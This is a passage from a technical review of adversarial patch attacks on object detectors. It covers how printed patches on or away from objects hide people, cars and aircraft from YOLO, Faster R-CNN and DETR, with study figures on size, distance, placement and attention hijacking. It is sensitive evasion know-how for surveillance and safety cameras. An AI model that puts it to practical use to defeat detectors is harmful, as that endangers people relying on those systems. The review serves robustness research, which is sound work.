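| YOLOv5 | 56.4 | 45.5% |
| YOLOv8 | 60.3 | 39.6% |
| YOLO11 | 49.9 | 48.9% |

YOLOv8 lies between YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 on both measures, and YOLO11 is the easiest of the four to fool. If dropping anchors and objectness gave much protection, the two newest detectors should have been the hardest to fool. But the study has no random-patch results for them, so some of the differences may reflect how well each model detects a covered person.

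By contrast, *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) found YOLOv7 slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8 to patches placed below traffic lights, and attributed the difference to YOLOv8's better training and stronger regularization. Those patches were mainly meant to change the colour the detector reported, so the result is limited evidence about patches that make detectors miss objects.

An attack's effect can vary more between models of the same version than between versions. The Voronoi clothing patterns, trained on YOLOv10b, lowered AP by an average of 18 points on YOLOv9e but 50 points on YOLOv9s, and neither YOLOv9 model has an objectness score. Liang and colleagues' results for YOLO11s and YOLO26s also show that an attack that uses a suitable class loss can hide people from recent versions.

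The evidence gives little reason to think that removing anchors and objectness makes a detector harder to fool. Low attack success rates on detectors without them have more to do with small or restricted patterns, diluted tests and patches trained on other detectors. YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 each exist in versions with and without anchors and objectness, on the same backbone. Attacking both versions of each detector, with a loss suited to each version, would separate the effect of the output design from that of the backbone. Dimitriu and colleagues tested only the versions without anchors and objectness, and their truck texture cut AP to 4.91 on YOLOv3u and 13.81 on YOLOv5u.

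## Patches on the object: position, size and alignment

A patch on the object affects the detector in two ways. It covers part of the person or car, which removes evidence for the object, and its trained pattern lowers the scores of boxes centred nearby. A plain sheet of cardboard has only the first effect.

### Covering the object and adding a pattern

Each pixel of the patched image is

(1 − m) × photograph + m × patch

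where m is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it. The first term loses the same part of the object whatever the patch shows, so training can change only the second. The gap between a trained patch and a control patch therefore measures the effect of the training.

The balance depends heavily on the object. Wu and colleagues tested two patches, one plain grey and one trained to hide people, on all 20 kinds of object in Pascal VOC. The table gives the average precision (AP) for four of these kinds.

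| Object | No patch | Grey patch | Patch trained on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 77.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Horse | 84.5 | 22.7 | 8.3 |
| Person | 83.3 | 35.8 | 5.5 |
| Television | 75.4 | 61.8 | 12.4 |

For aeroplanes, covering the object accounts for almost the whole drop in AP. For televisions, covering lowers AP by 14 points and the trained pattern lowers it by a further 49. Another patch, trained on horses, cut the AP for horses to 27.9, but the grey patch cut it to 22.7, so the drop is not evidence of a strong attack.

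The measured effect of the trained pattern also depends on the control, ranging from 33 to 41 points of AP for people on YOLOv2. AP was 10.7 with the trained patch, compared with 43.4 with a piece of a Georges Seurat painting that resembles it, 48 with the grey patch and 52 with random noise.

With a large patch, it can be impossible to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the object. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (*Breaking the Illusion*, 2024) placed printed patches over household objects and a picture of a person, and recorded YOLOv5's confidence in each. They credited a low score to the pattern only if a noise patch of the same size left the score at least 0.3 higher. At 16 × 16 cm, they had no valid result for the bottle or the potted plant because the patch hid too much of them.

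### Why the patch has to be centred

Thys and colleagues always trained their patch at the centre of the person's box. When it failed on test photographs, it was usually off-centre, and they found that the position of the printed patch also seemed quite important. They give no figures for either observation, but the detector's structure suggests why position matters.

Suppose a person 170 cm tall spans 256 pixels of a 416 × 416 image, so that 1 cm is about 1.5 pixels. A 40 cm patch is then 60 pixels wide, or nearly two of YOLOv2's 32-pixel grid cells. Raising it by 25 cm moves it 38 pixels, which is more than one cell. The cell at the centre of the body would normally produce the person's box. The patch now sits higher than that cell instead of covering it, an arrangement that training never included, and the hips are visible again. If one box centred in that cell or a neighbouring one stays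 above the confidence threshold, the detector still reports the person.

The patch keeps some of its effect because each cell responds to a region much larger than itself. But training on many photographs doesn't solve the problem. People stand in different places, so the patch lands at many positions on the grid, but it stays at the same position on the body.

A patch can also become misaligned without moving. The box of a standing person 170 cm tall has its centre 85 cm above the floor. If a table hides the lowest 80 cm, the box covers only the visible part, and its centre rises to 125 cm. A patch held at 85 cm is then 40 cm too low, and the table also hides part of it.

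One remedy is to shift the patch at random during training, as Wu and colleagues did. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did the same around the upper body for patches aimed at high-mounted cameras. Another remedy is to repeat a small pattern across the whole garment, so that some copy of it is always near the centre of the box. Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, did this because the clothing supplier could not guarantee where a print would land on the shirt. In training, the tiles covered each person's clothing without being centred on it. The printed shirt, with tiles 8 cm wide, hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 89% of video frames, compared with 42% for an ordinary patch on the chest. The tiles also covered more of the shirt, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from easier alignment.

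Tiling the pattern creates seams between neighbouring tiles. Huang and colleagues found that blending the tiles with a standard graphics technique neutralized the attack because it changed the optimized pixels, so they ran the seams through parts of the pattern where changes affected the detector's loss least.

The angle of the patch also matters. In Schack and colleagues' tests, YOLOv5's confidence in the picture of a person was 0.19 when the patch faced the camera squarely. When the patch was turned by 30°, the confidence ranged from 0.19 to 0.52, depending on the axis and direction. Turning the patch mattered less for the bottle, whose score stayed at zero for five of the six 30° turns.

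### How large a patch has to be

Larger patches generally work better, but their effect can increase abruptly with size. In Schack and colleagues' picture of a person, the detector's confidence was 0.70 without a patch, 0.68 with a 4 cm patch and 0.17 with a 7 cm patch. An 11 cm patch removed the detection. For a tennis racket, a 7 cm patch lowered the confidence from 0.92 to 0.86, and an 11 cm patch lowered it to 0.09.

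Niederhut tested whether a patch should be the same size in use as in training. Niederhut trained two patches, one covering 30% of the person's bounding box and the other 20%, then printed each on shirts at two sizes and filmed one person wearing them from 2 metres away. The success rate is the share of frames in which YOLOv2 reported no person.

| Pattern | Printed size | Success rate | Mean confidence |
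|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 30% | 35 × 25 cm | 43% | 0.33 |
| Trained at 30% | 25 × 19 cm | 22% | 0.50 |
| Trained at 20% | 25 × 19 cm | 2% | 0.64 |
| Trained at 20% | 35 × 25 cm | 0% | 0.70 |
| Checkerboard control | Front of the shirt | 0% | 0.83 |

The smaller print has 54% of the area of the larger one, and with the first pattern it was about half as successful. But the second pattern failed at both sizes, so success doesn't depend on area alone, contrary to the paper's title. Niederhut suggests that useful gradients may be hard to find when training a very small patch. Each row comes from about 200 frames of a single six-second video. There is only one patch per training size, so an unlucky training run could also explain the failure.

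### Distance and lost detail

As a person walks away from the camera, the patch and the body shrink together in the image. The patch still covers the same share of the person, but fewer pixels capture its pattern.

Take a camera that records 1920 × 1080 pixels with a horizontal field of view of 60°. Its focal length in pixels is 960 / tan 30°, or about 1,663, and the width of an object in the frame is

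width in pixels = 1,663 × width in metres / distance in metres

The detector then shrinks the frame to 416 pixels across. For a patch 40 cm wide, this gives:

| | At 3 metres | At 15 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Patch width in the camera frame | 222 pixels | 44 pixels |
| Patch width after shrinking | 48 pixels | 9.6 pixels |
| Pixels in the whole patch after shrinking | About 2,300 | About 92 |
| Narrowest stripe that fills one pixel | 0.8 cm | 4.2 cm |

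Black and white stripes 2 cm wide would remain distinct at 3 metres but blur into grey at 15 metres, where the patch would act much like a plain grey control patch. The person is still 41 pixels tall at that distance, which may be enough for a detection. An input 640 pixels across would help a little, because the patch would then span 14.8 pixels at 15 metres and stripes about 2.7 cm wide would remain distinct.

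Shrinking a frame can make an adversarial pattern fail while leaving enough detail for the detector to find the person. Niederhut's tiled shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 89% of frames at the full 1920 × 1080 pixels, in 79% after shrinking to 960 × 540, and in 7% after shrinking to 480 × 270. YOLOv2 found the person in the other 93% of the smallest frames, even though they also showed the person in less detail.

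The result may depend on how the frames were shrunk as well as on their size. A common YOLOv2 input is 416 pixels across, which is smaller than any of these frames. If Niederhut used that setting, the detector received images of the same final size in all three tests. In that case, the first reduction may have averaged away detail that the detector's own resizing would have kept.

A patch can also be too close to the camera to work best. *MVPatch* (2023) compared four patches in 3,984 photographs taken from 1 to 4 metres away. Two were strongest at 1 metre and two at 2 metres, and all four weakened beyond those distances. Many tests cover only a small part of the range that matters for surveillance cameras. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, for example, describes 1 to 1.5 metres as a moderate distance.

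### Training for near and far

In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues tested printed patches of 72 × 50 cm at distances from 3.5 to 41 metres. A patch trained without their two additions made YOLOv5 miss people in 22% of cases on average, compared with 5% for a random pattern. They attribute the low success rate partly to training that imitates distance by shrinking the digital patch, which leaves out haze, blur from the lens and sensor, and the sharpening and colour changes that a camera applies afterwards.

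To imitate these effects, they photographed printed images at distances from 4 to 40 metres and fitted a model with 15 adjustable parameters. Using this model in training raised the average success rate to 65%. When they instead made the usual random changes in colour and noise three or ten times larger for an older attack, its success rate fell from 22% to 10% and 8%, respectively.

A distant camera records only the coarse shapes in a patch, and the shapes that worked at long range still conflicted with those that worked close up. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained mostly on distant people first, to settle the coarse shapes. They then trained mostly on nearby people, adding fine texture while a penalty discouraged changes to the coarse shapes. They also used smaller pieces of the patch for the nearby people. Together, these steps raised average success to 74%.

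The patch trained on YOLOv5 succeeded only 34% of the time against Mask R-CNN, but one trained on two versions of Mask R-CNN succeeded 74% of the time. Two-stage detectors are therefore vulnerable over this range too.

Two studies from 2026 design the patch or its training to tolerate changes of scale. Li and colleagues use a self-similar patch, in which parts of the pattern resemble the whole. For example, a 40 cm pattern might contain a 20 cm copy of itself. At 6 metres, the full pattern occupies as many pixels as the small copy does at 3 metres, so the detector receives a similar image at both distances. The small copy can also help when the camera is so close that part of the patch falls outside the frame. Li and colleagues introduce two geometric measures, Local Patch Shift and Embedded Boundary Gap, to analyse how changing one part of such a pattern affects the optimization of the whole.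 They report high success rates on several detectors in digital tests, and also tested the patch in simulation and in front of real cameras under different lighting, motion and viewing angles.

*The Vanishing-Truth Patch* (2026) addresses aerial images, in which an object's size depends partly on the aircraft or satellite taking the picture. Its training adapts the size of a single patch to the geometry of each target, so the attacker doesn't need a separate patch for every scale. *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2021) had a similar aim. The newer attack outperformed the methods it was compared with on YOLOv3, YOLOv5s and YOLOv5l, using MAR20, a dataset of military aircraft photographed from above. All three detectors use anchors, so the result may not carry over to newer YOLO versions without them, such as YOLOv8.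 Tests on aircraft also need a careful control, because a plain grey patch was itself effective at hiding aeroplanes in Wu and colleagues' tests.

### Searching for content, place and size together

Most of these attacks fix the position and size of the patch before training its pattern. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, search for all three at once, separately for each image. Their black-box attacker can only submit a limited number of images and read the detector's scores. The search picks a promising position, tries small random changes to the pixels, and keeps adjusting them in the direction that lowers the score. If the score stops falling, the search enlarges the patch. The patch can go anywhere in the image, although the search favours positions on or near an object.

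The study counts a patch as successful only if it lowers the highest score for the original class by at least 0.25 and to 0.10 or less. The minimum drop excludes objects that the detector barely found without the patch. The test uses the patched photograph without any random rotation, resizing or lighting changes.

A patch can fail on the plain image, which is the view the camera actually records, even when the object's average score over random changes is low. Suppose the object scores 0.05 in nine altered views and 0.40 in the plain one. The average is 0.085, which meets the limit of 0.10, but a detector with a threshold of 0.25 would report the object in the plain image. The study therefore records performance under random changes separately and never counts it as success.

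The table shows the share of images that passed the test. YOLOS is a detector built on a transformer, a different kind of neural network.

| Detector | Patch grows when needed | Fixed at 160 pixels | Fixed at 80 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 71.1% | 48.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 79.6% | 66.2% |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 55.4% | 36.0% |

Patches that started small and could grow to 160 pixels beat patches fixed at that size, probably because a small patch has far fewer pixels to search and enlarging it preserves the progress already made. The median patch covered 8.32% of the image for YOLOv5 (120 × 120 pixels in a 416 × 416 image) and 0.92% for Faster R-CNN (40 × 40 pixels).

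Faster R-CNN was thus the easier target. In Zhu and colleagues' white-box tests, by contrast, hiding a person from Faster R-CNN took a larger patch area than hiding one from YOLOv3. But the new study measures patch area as a share of the image, not of the object, and a 120-pixel square could cover a small object completely. The study reports no results for a plain patch of the same size, so it doesn't show how often covering the object would be enough. It also counts a change of label as a success. In one example, a patch changed the detection from a boat with a score of 0.91 to a cat with a score of 0.92.

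Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The median number of queries for YOLOv5 is 1,079 in one table and 49 in another. For Faster R-CNN, the listed drop in confidence is 0.075, which cannot be the mean or the median if nearly 90% of images had a drop of at least 0.25.

The evidence also doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that placement plays a key role. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues removed the information about objects and texture that guided the patch's position, the success rate was 78.9% on YOLOv5 and 89.6% on Faster R-CNN, almost the same as before.

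The researchers also printed one patch for a bottle and photographed it from about half a metre away. YOLOv5 labelled that bottle a chair from the front and a television when the view was tilted. With the patch on two other bottles, YOLOv5 still detected a bottle, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but misplaced the box. Neither of these two results would have passed the study's digital test.

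## How a patch hides objects it does not touch

An off-object patch makes a detector miss an object elsewhere in the scene without covering any part of it. For example, a poster on a wall might hide a pedestrian several metres away. The pedestrian's own pixels are unchanged, so the poster can only work through connections inside the detector that link the poster's pixels to the scores of the pedestrian's boxes.

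### How distant pixels affect a detection

The receptive field of a detector's output is the part of the image that can influence that output, and this field grows with every layer. A filter in the first layer might combine 3 × 3 pixels. A second layer of such filters draws on 5 × 5 pixels, and a third on 7 × 7. Detectors also shrink the feature map several times, so later layers widen the field by more. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) reports that the receptive fields of YOLOv2's final outputs span the whole image.

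Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, give a formula for the largest number of feature-map positions that a patch can affect in each direction:

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

Here p is the width of the patch, r is the width of the receptive field, s is the distance between neighbouring positions, and the brackets mean rounding up. A 100-pixel patch with r = 300 and s = 32 can affect up to 13 positions across. The number is smaller near the edge of an image because some of those positions would lie outside it. The table below assumes a 100-pixel patch 5 pixels from the top-left corner of a 416 × 416 image, YOLOv2's grid of 13 × 13 cells, and three invented receptive fields.

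| Width of receptive field | Cells the patch can affect | Share of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 5 × 5 | 15% |
| 300 pixels | 8 × 8 | 38% |
| 600 pixels | 13 × 13 | 100% |

An older detector, R-CNN, cut each candidate region out of the photograph and ran the network on that region alone, so a patch outside the region could not affect the result. This was slow, so Faster R-CNN cuts the regions out of a feature map computed once for the whole photograph. The features inside a region of this map carry information from outside it.

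Detectors learn to use this information because it improves accuracy. A small blurred shape is more likely to be a car if it is on a road than if it is in the sky. Relying on this information can also cause errors without an attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) cites an experiment by Rosenfeld in which moving an ordinary object around in the background occasionally made other objects go undetected or change label.

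However, the receptive field only limits how far a patch's influence can reach. How strongly a patch in the corner can affect a distant object depends on the detector's learned weights.

### DPatch: labelling only the patch

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, developed an early attack of this kind. They pasted a small square, 40 × 40 pixels by default, into the top-left corner of each photograph. They then gave the frozen detector false labels in which the patch was the only object:

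[patch x, patch y, patch width, patch height, class]

Each training step changes the patch to lower the detector's usual training loss on these labels. If the photograph shows a bicycle and a dog, the loss is lowest when the detector reports the patch and neither of them. The targeted version labels the patch as a real class, such as "television", and the untargeted version uses class 0. (The paper's formula for the untargeted version instead maximizes the loss on the true objects, which contradicts its description of the training.)

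The table gives mAP on Pascal VOC 2007. The Faster R-CNN model has a ResNet-101 backbone.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.10 | 65.70 |
| Untargeted | 2.90 | 0.00 as printed, about 3.4 from the per-class figures |
| Targeted | 0.98 | 1.85 |
| Trained on the other detector | 1.72 | 0.02 |

Liu and colleagues write that the untargeted patch reduces mAP to 0 for both detectors, but this conflicts with the 2.90 for Faster R-CNN and with YOLO's per-class results, which average 3.4. Seven of YOLO's 20 classes have an AP of 9.1, and these account for nearly all of that average. The repeated value probably comes from the VOC 2007 scoring rule, which samples precision at eleven levels of recall. A class with a single correct detection at the top of its ranking can score one eleventh, or 9.1%. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, since YOLO finds almost nothing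 whether its mAP is 0 or 3.4.

The class assigned to the patch mattered more. After the same number of training steps, patches labelled "cow" and "television" left Faster R-CNN with an mAP below 1, while those labelled "bike" and "boat" left it with 24.72 and 33.50.

Liu and colleagues also counted where the detectors' candidate regions fell. The regions were spread over the image without a patch, but gathered around the patch when it was added. This fits the aim of the false labels, but doesn't by itself mean that the real objects no longer have candidate regions.

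### Keeping the pixels valid

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, point out that DPatch never kept its pixel values within the valid range of 0 to 1. A pixel with a value of 50 would be fifty times brighter than white, which no printer or screen can reproduce, but the detector's code still accepts it. Because a filter multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, such a value can produce extreme features far from the patch.

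Invalid pixel values may also explain why DPatch transferred so well, since extreme values could overwhelm almost any network. Its Faster R-CNN patch damaged YOLO's detection more than its YOLO patch did. In the study by Wu and colleagues and the study of unmanned stores, patches with valid pixels transferred only weakly from Faster R-CNN to YOLO.

Lee and Kolter dropped the false labels and trained the patch to increase the detector's loss on the real objects:

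maximize E[ J( f( paste(x, t(P)) ), y ) ]

where y is the list of true boxes and classes, J is the detector's training loss, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the general training formula. At each step, every patch pixel moves up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. The algorithm then clips the result to the valid range.

The two methods were compared on YOLOv3 with COCO photographs, first without clipping and then with it. The table gives mAP at three confidence thresholds.

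| Threshold | No patch | DPatch, unclipped | Direct loss, unclipped | DPatch, clipped | Direct loss, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 9.21 | 0.25 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 7.23 | 0.1 | 34.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 4.88 | 0.05 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

With valid pixels, the direct loss removed about 42 of the 55 points at the lowest threshold, and DPatch removed about 16. Both methods did worse in the last two columns partly because the patches were clipped and partly because they varied in size, angle, brightness and position. The unclipped patches were always 120 pixels wide and in the top-left corner.

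The clipped patches were placed at random, so they sometimes covered objects. Lee and Kolter describe the clipped DPatch as only marginally better than a random image, so covering objects may account for much of its 16-point effect. Covering cannot explain the further 26 points that separate the two methods, because both used patches of the same size.

Lee and Kolter suspect that DPatch struggles because its labels contain only one box, which belongs to a single grid cell. If a photograph shows ten objects, all ten count as background under these labels. Reporting them can raise the objectness part of the loss, but not the parts for box position and class, which the detector computes only where the labels contain an object. Most of the loss therefore disappears once the detector recognizes the patch, even if it still reports the ten objects, as detectors often did in practice. With the true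 labels, all ten objects contribute to every part of the loss, which rises most when the detector misses them all. This explanation is plausible, but Lee and Kolter didn't test it separately.

Lee and Kolter also printed a patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam connected to YOLOv3 in natural light. The detector stopped reporting objects that the patch did not touch, including moving ones, as long as the patch stayed still. The effect was weaker on objects further from the patch. When the patch was at the side of the scene, they had to enlarge it to hide distant objects, and it failed against the most confident detections. They illustrate the demonstration with still images and a video but give no frame counts, so it shows that the attack can work in front of a camera but not how often it does.

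### Why false detections distort the score

A patch can lower mAP without hiding any objects. Suppose ten photographs each show one car, and the detector finds every car with a confidence of 0.9, for an AP of 100. A patch in the corner of each photograph then makes the detector report a false car there with a confidence of 0.99. The detector still finds all ten real cars, but the ten false ones rank above them. By the time the evaluator has counted every real car, only half of the boxes are correct, so AP drops to 50 under the usual scoring. With three false cars per patch, AP drops to 25, although recall is 100% in both cases.

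Both attacks above can cause this. DPatch trains the patch to attract a detection, and the loss that Lee and Kolter maximize also rises when the detector reports an object in empty background. Their maps of YOLOv3's output show the patch attracting most candidate boxes. *Carpet-bombing patch* (Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2022) attributes the success of both attacks to such false positives.

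That account doesn't fully explain DPatch's results. A false television detection lowers only the AP for televisions, but Liu and colleagues' television patch also left each of the other 19 classes with an AP of 9.09 or less. Faster R-CNN must have missed most of the objects in those classes, given them the wrong label or box, or reported false objects of many classes besides televisions. Lee and Kolter's mAP is harder to interpret because their loss doesn't tie false detections to one class.

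Saha and colleagues dealt with the problem by discarding false detections on the patch before computing AP. They also used only photographs in which no object of the attacked class overlapped the patch. Any drop in their scores must therefore come from changes in the detections of real objects or from false detections elsewhere in the image.

### Hiding one class from the corner

Saha and colleagues tried to make YOLOv2 miss every object of one chosen class without affecting detection of other classes. Their patch measures 100 × 100 pixels in a 416 × 416 image, or 5.8% of the area, and sits in the top-left corner. Training lowers the score for the chosen class in every grid cell that should detect it, without targeting objectness.

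Universal patches, one trained for each of the 20 Pascal VOC classes, lowered the mean AP from 76.85 to 56.24 on photographs held out of training. The effect varied widely between classes.

| Class | No patch | Corner patch |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 79.25 | 29.66 |
| Train | 87.59 | 42.07 |
| Cat | 80.59 | 44.41 |
| Car | 79.47 | 60.26 |
| Person | 75.41 | 65.20 |
| Dining table | 77.39 | 77.12 |

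Aeroplanes and trains usually appear against the sky or on tracks, so YOLOv2 may depend more on the surroundings to recognize them. That doesn't explain the result for cats, which appear in many different places. On street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, patches trained for the purpose lowered AP from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for pedestrians.

In a separate experiment with a new patch for every photograph, control patches had almost no effect. The mAP was 76.04 without a patch, 76.33 with a white square, 76.20 with random noise and 75.93 with an unrelated object pasted into the corner. The optimized patch lowered it to 55.42. Practically all of the damage therefore came from the trained pattern, whereas patches placed on an object often do a large part of their damage by covering it.

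The effect of a universal patch depended heavily on its size. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels barely changed the mAP, leaving it at 76.47, and one of 75 × 75 pixels left it at 72.25.

These scores may understate how many objects a working system would miss, because Saha and colleagues kept every box with a confidence above 0.005.

They also tried lowering objectness instead of the class score, again with one patch per photograph. This left an mAP of 58.49, about three points worse for the attacker than the 55.42 from the class loss, even though it ran for 2,000 steps instead of 250. Thys and colleagues had found that lowering objectness worked far better for patches held by people. The two studies are not directly comparable, because this attack had to push the scores below 0.005, which is much harder than getting them below the threshold of 0.4 that Thys and colleagues used.

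The scoring also favors the class loss, because a train that YOLOv2 reports as a bus counts as missed. Corner patches can change labels. When Saha and colleagues trained patches to make YOLOv2 label every object in a photograph as one chosen class, its mAP against the false labels rose from 0 to 18.61. Although the objectness result shows a slightly smaller drop, it is therefore better evidence that objects vanish, because low objectness rules out every label.

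### Testing whether context is the cause

If the corner patch works through the detector's wide view of the scene, narrowing that view should weaken the patch. Saha and colleagues tested this by changing YOLOv2 in several ways and training new patches against each version.

In one version, they replaced the filters in the later layers with 1 × 1 filters, which combine the numbers at one position without drawing on its neighbours. The receptive field then stops growing at those layers. In another, they kept the architecture but added a penalty during training for relying on anything outside an object's box. The penalty uses the derivatives of the detection's score with respect to the features in a middle layer. With bᵢⱼ as the total size of these derivatives at position (i, j), the added loss is

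L = −(Σ bᵢⱼ inside the box) / (Σ bᵢⱼ over the whole map)

If 30% of the influence on a detection comes from inside its box, the loss is −0.3. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when all the influence comes from inside the box.

A third version was trained on photographs with objects pasted in from unrelated scenes, so that the surroundings predicted the objects less reliably. A comparison version used ordinary adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data but does not specifically limit the detector's use of context.

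| Version of YOLOv2 | mAP without patch | mAP with patch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.61 |
| 1 × 1 filters in later layers | 59.55 | 59.57 | None |
| Penalty on outside influence | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.25 |
| Out-of-context training images | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.32 |
| Adversarial training, 30-step attack | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.00 |

The 1 × 1 filters removed the effect completely but lowered accuracy on clean images by 17 points. The drop was greatest for large objects, with AP falling from 76.96 to 43.04 for sofas but only from 79.47 to 73.98 for cars. A narrow receptive field cannot cover a whole sofa, whereas the penalty adapts to the size of each box. The penalty lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point and cut the patch's effect nearly in half.

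Together, these results strongly suggest that the patch acts through YOLOv2's use of the wider image. The test with 1 × 1 filters is somewhat imprecise, because it also reduces the network's capacity, and a weaker detector might respond differently for other reasons. The penalty leaves the architecture and the clean accuracy almost unchanged, so the smaller drop is harder to explain otherwise. Adversarial training left the drop at 20 points, which suggests that retraining alone does not help.

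The tests reveal less about what kind of signal the patch sends. The signal might imitate meaningful context, such as a scene in which trains never occur, or it might be strong but meaningless and travel along the same connections. Pasting a real but unrelated object into the corner changed the mAP by only 0.11 points, so an odd scene is evidently not enough to hide objects.

Labarbarie and colleagues provide evidence for the second possibility. They trained a corner patch with no reference to boxes, classes or objectness. Their loss only maximizes the difference between the features of the patched and unpatched image, measured outside the patch's own area:

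maximize Σ ‖ (features with patch − features without patch) × mask ‖

where the mask is 0 on the patch and 1 elsewhere. After removing detections that overlapped the patch, they found that this cut YOLOv2's mAP from 72.77 to 59.04. The method of Saha and colleagues, under the same conditions, cut it to 52.29. Disrupting the shared features is thus enough to cause about two thirds of the damage. Even a patch trained on ImageNet photographs, which are meant for classification, lowered the mAP to 64.33.

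Labarbarie and colleagues also mapped where such a patch changes the features of ResNet-50, an image classifier that many detectors use as a backbone. The changes were strongest close to the patch. This agrees with the webcam demonstration, in which objects far from the patch were harder to hide. A patch therefore does not affect every part of the image equally, even when the receptive field covers the whole image.

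### Faster R-CNN and newer detectors

The causal tests used only YOLOv2, and the DPatch results for Faster R-CNN relied on invalid pixels. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) ran a better test of Faster R-CNN in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*. They pasted a patch next to each aircraft in overhead photographs, at a distance that depended on the aircraft's size, and trained it to lower the average objectness of all detections. For comparison, they trained other patches to be placed on the aircraft.

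The table shows the AP that remained when each patch was tested on the detector it was trained against, with the AP on clean images set to 100.

| Detector | Patch beside the aircraft | Patch on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 20.72 | 6.33 |
| YOLOv3 | 64.50 | 59.24 |
| YOLOv5s | 60.68 | 63.60 |
| YOLOv5x | 62.65 | 73.90 |
| SSD | 44.62 | 25.14 |
| Faster R-CNN | 30.27 | 32.90 |
| Swin Transformer | 57.91 | 73.61 |

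Faster R-CNN lost about 70% of its AP to patches beside the aircraft, more than any detector except YOLOv2. Its second stage evidently gave it little protection, which is to be expected if the features inside each region already contain information about the patch. Patches beside the aircraft worked better than patches on the aircraft against Faster R-CNN, both YOLOv5 models and the Swin Transformer.

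The comparison has weaknesses. Lian and colleagues give no random-noise result for patches beside the aircraft, reasoning that these patches cover nothing. A false detection of an aircraft on the patch would also lower AP, even if the detector missed no real aircraft. Every aircraft had its own patch close by, so the study provides evidence about the effect of an object's immediate surroundings, but not about whether a single poster can affect a whole scene.

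A conspicuous pattern alone does not produce the effect. Liu and colleagues found that a patch designed to make image classifiers report a toaster did not affect Faster R-CNN's detections. *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images* (2023) compared DETR, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on images with adversarial stickers of random size and position. A sticker that overlapped no object did not affect the detection of objects elsewhere in the image.

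DETR belongs to a newer family of detectors built on transformers, which connect distant parts of an image more directly than YOLO does. In a transformer layer, every position in the feature map has a query and a key, both lists of numbers. The network compares each position's query with the keys at all positions and takes more information from the positions that match better. A function called softmax turns the match scores into shares that add up to 100%.

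Suppose the query at a pedestrian's position has match scores of 2 with the pedestrian's body, 1 with the road and 0 with a patch in the corner. The shares are then 67%, 24% and 9%. If the patch raises its match score to 8, it gets 99.7% regardless of its distance from the pedestrian, and almost nothing from the pedestrian's own position passes through this part of the layer.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, trained patches to do this to every query at once. They placed a 64 × 64 pixel patch, less than 0.64% of the image, near the top-left corner of each of 100 COCO photographs. Like Saha and colleagues, they kept the patch itself from distorting the score. They did this by ignoring any box with more than half its area on the patch. The table gives mAP for four versions of DETR. R50 and R101 are ResNet backbones of different depth, and DC5 means the feature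 map has twice the resolution.

| Version | No patch | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss plus attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 |
| DC5-R50 | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 |
| R101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 |
| DC5-R101 | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 |

The ordinary loss pushes every detection towards the "background" class, and the attention loss raises the match scores between the queries and the patch's key. On R101, the attention loss alone reduced mAP to 2.05, so misdirecting the first transformer layer was enough to hide nearly all objects.

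Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the ordinary loss's worse results to softmax, which is nearly flat when one share is already close to 100%. The gradient with respect to the match scores is then close to zero, and an attack that relies on it can make DETR look much more robust than it is. The same problem may affect the comparison with stickers, if the stickers were not trained to target attention.

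Detectors still have this weakness. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) attacked the attention of eight detection transformers and cut the mAP of DETR-R50 from 42.1 to 0.97. That attack perturbs the whole image, so it can change far more pixels than a patch in the corner can.

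## How position, distance and printing limit patches placed away from the object

A patch worn on the chest moves with the person and shrinks with them in the image as they walk away. A poster on a wall stays still, so its position relative to a pedestrian changes as they walk, and its size in the image depends on its own distance from the camera. The corner patches described above avoided both problems because the researchers pasted them at a fixed place and size.

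### A patch that has to work anywhere in the image

Pavlitskaya and colleagues, who tried to hide every object in an image from YOLOv3, measured success against a white patch of the same size in the same place:

success rate = average over images of max(0, 1 − N_adv / N_white)

N_adv is the number of objects that YOLOv3 reports with the trained patch, and N_white is the number it reports with the white patch. If it reports eight objects with the white patch and two with the trained one, the success rate for that image is 75%. The formula counts all detections, including false ones. If the trained patch hides six of the eight objects but causes three false detections, YOLOv3 reports five objects and the success rate is 37.5%.

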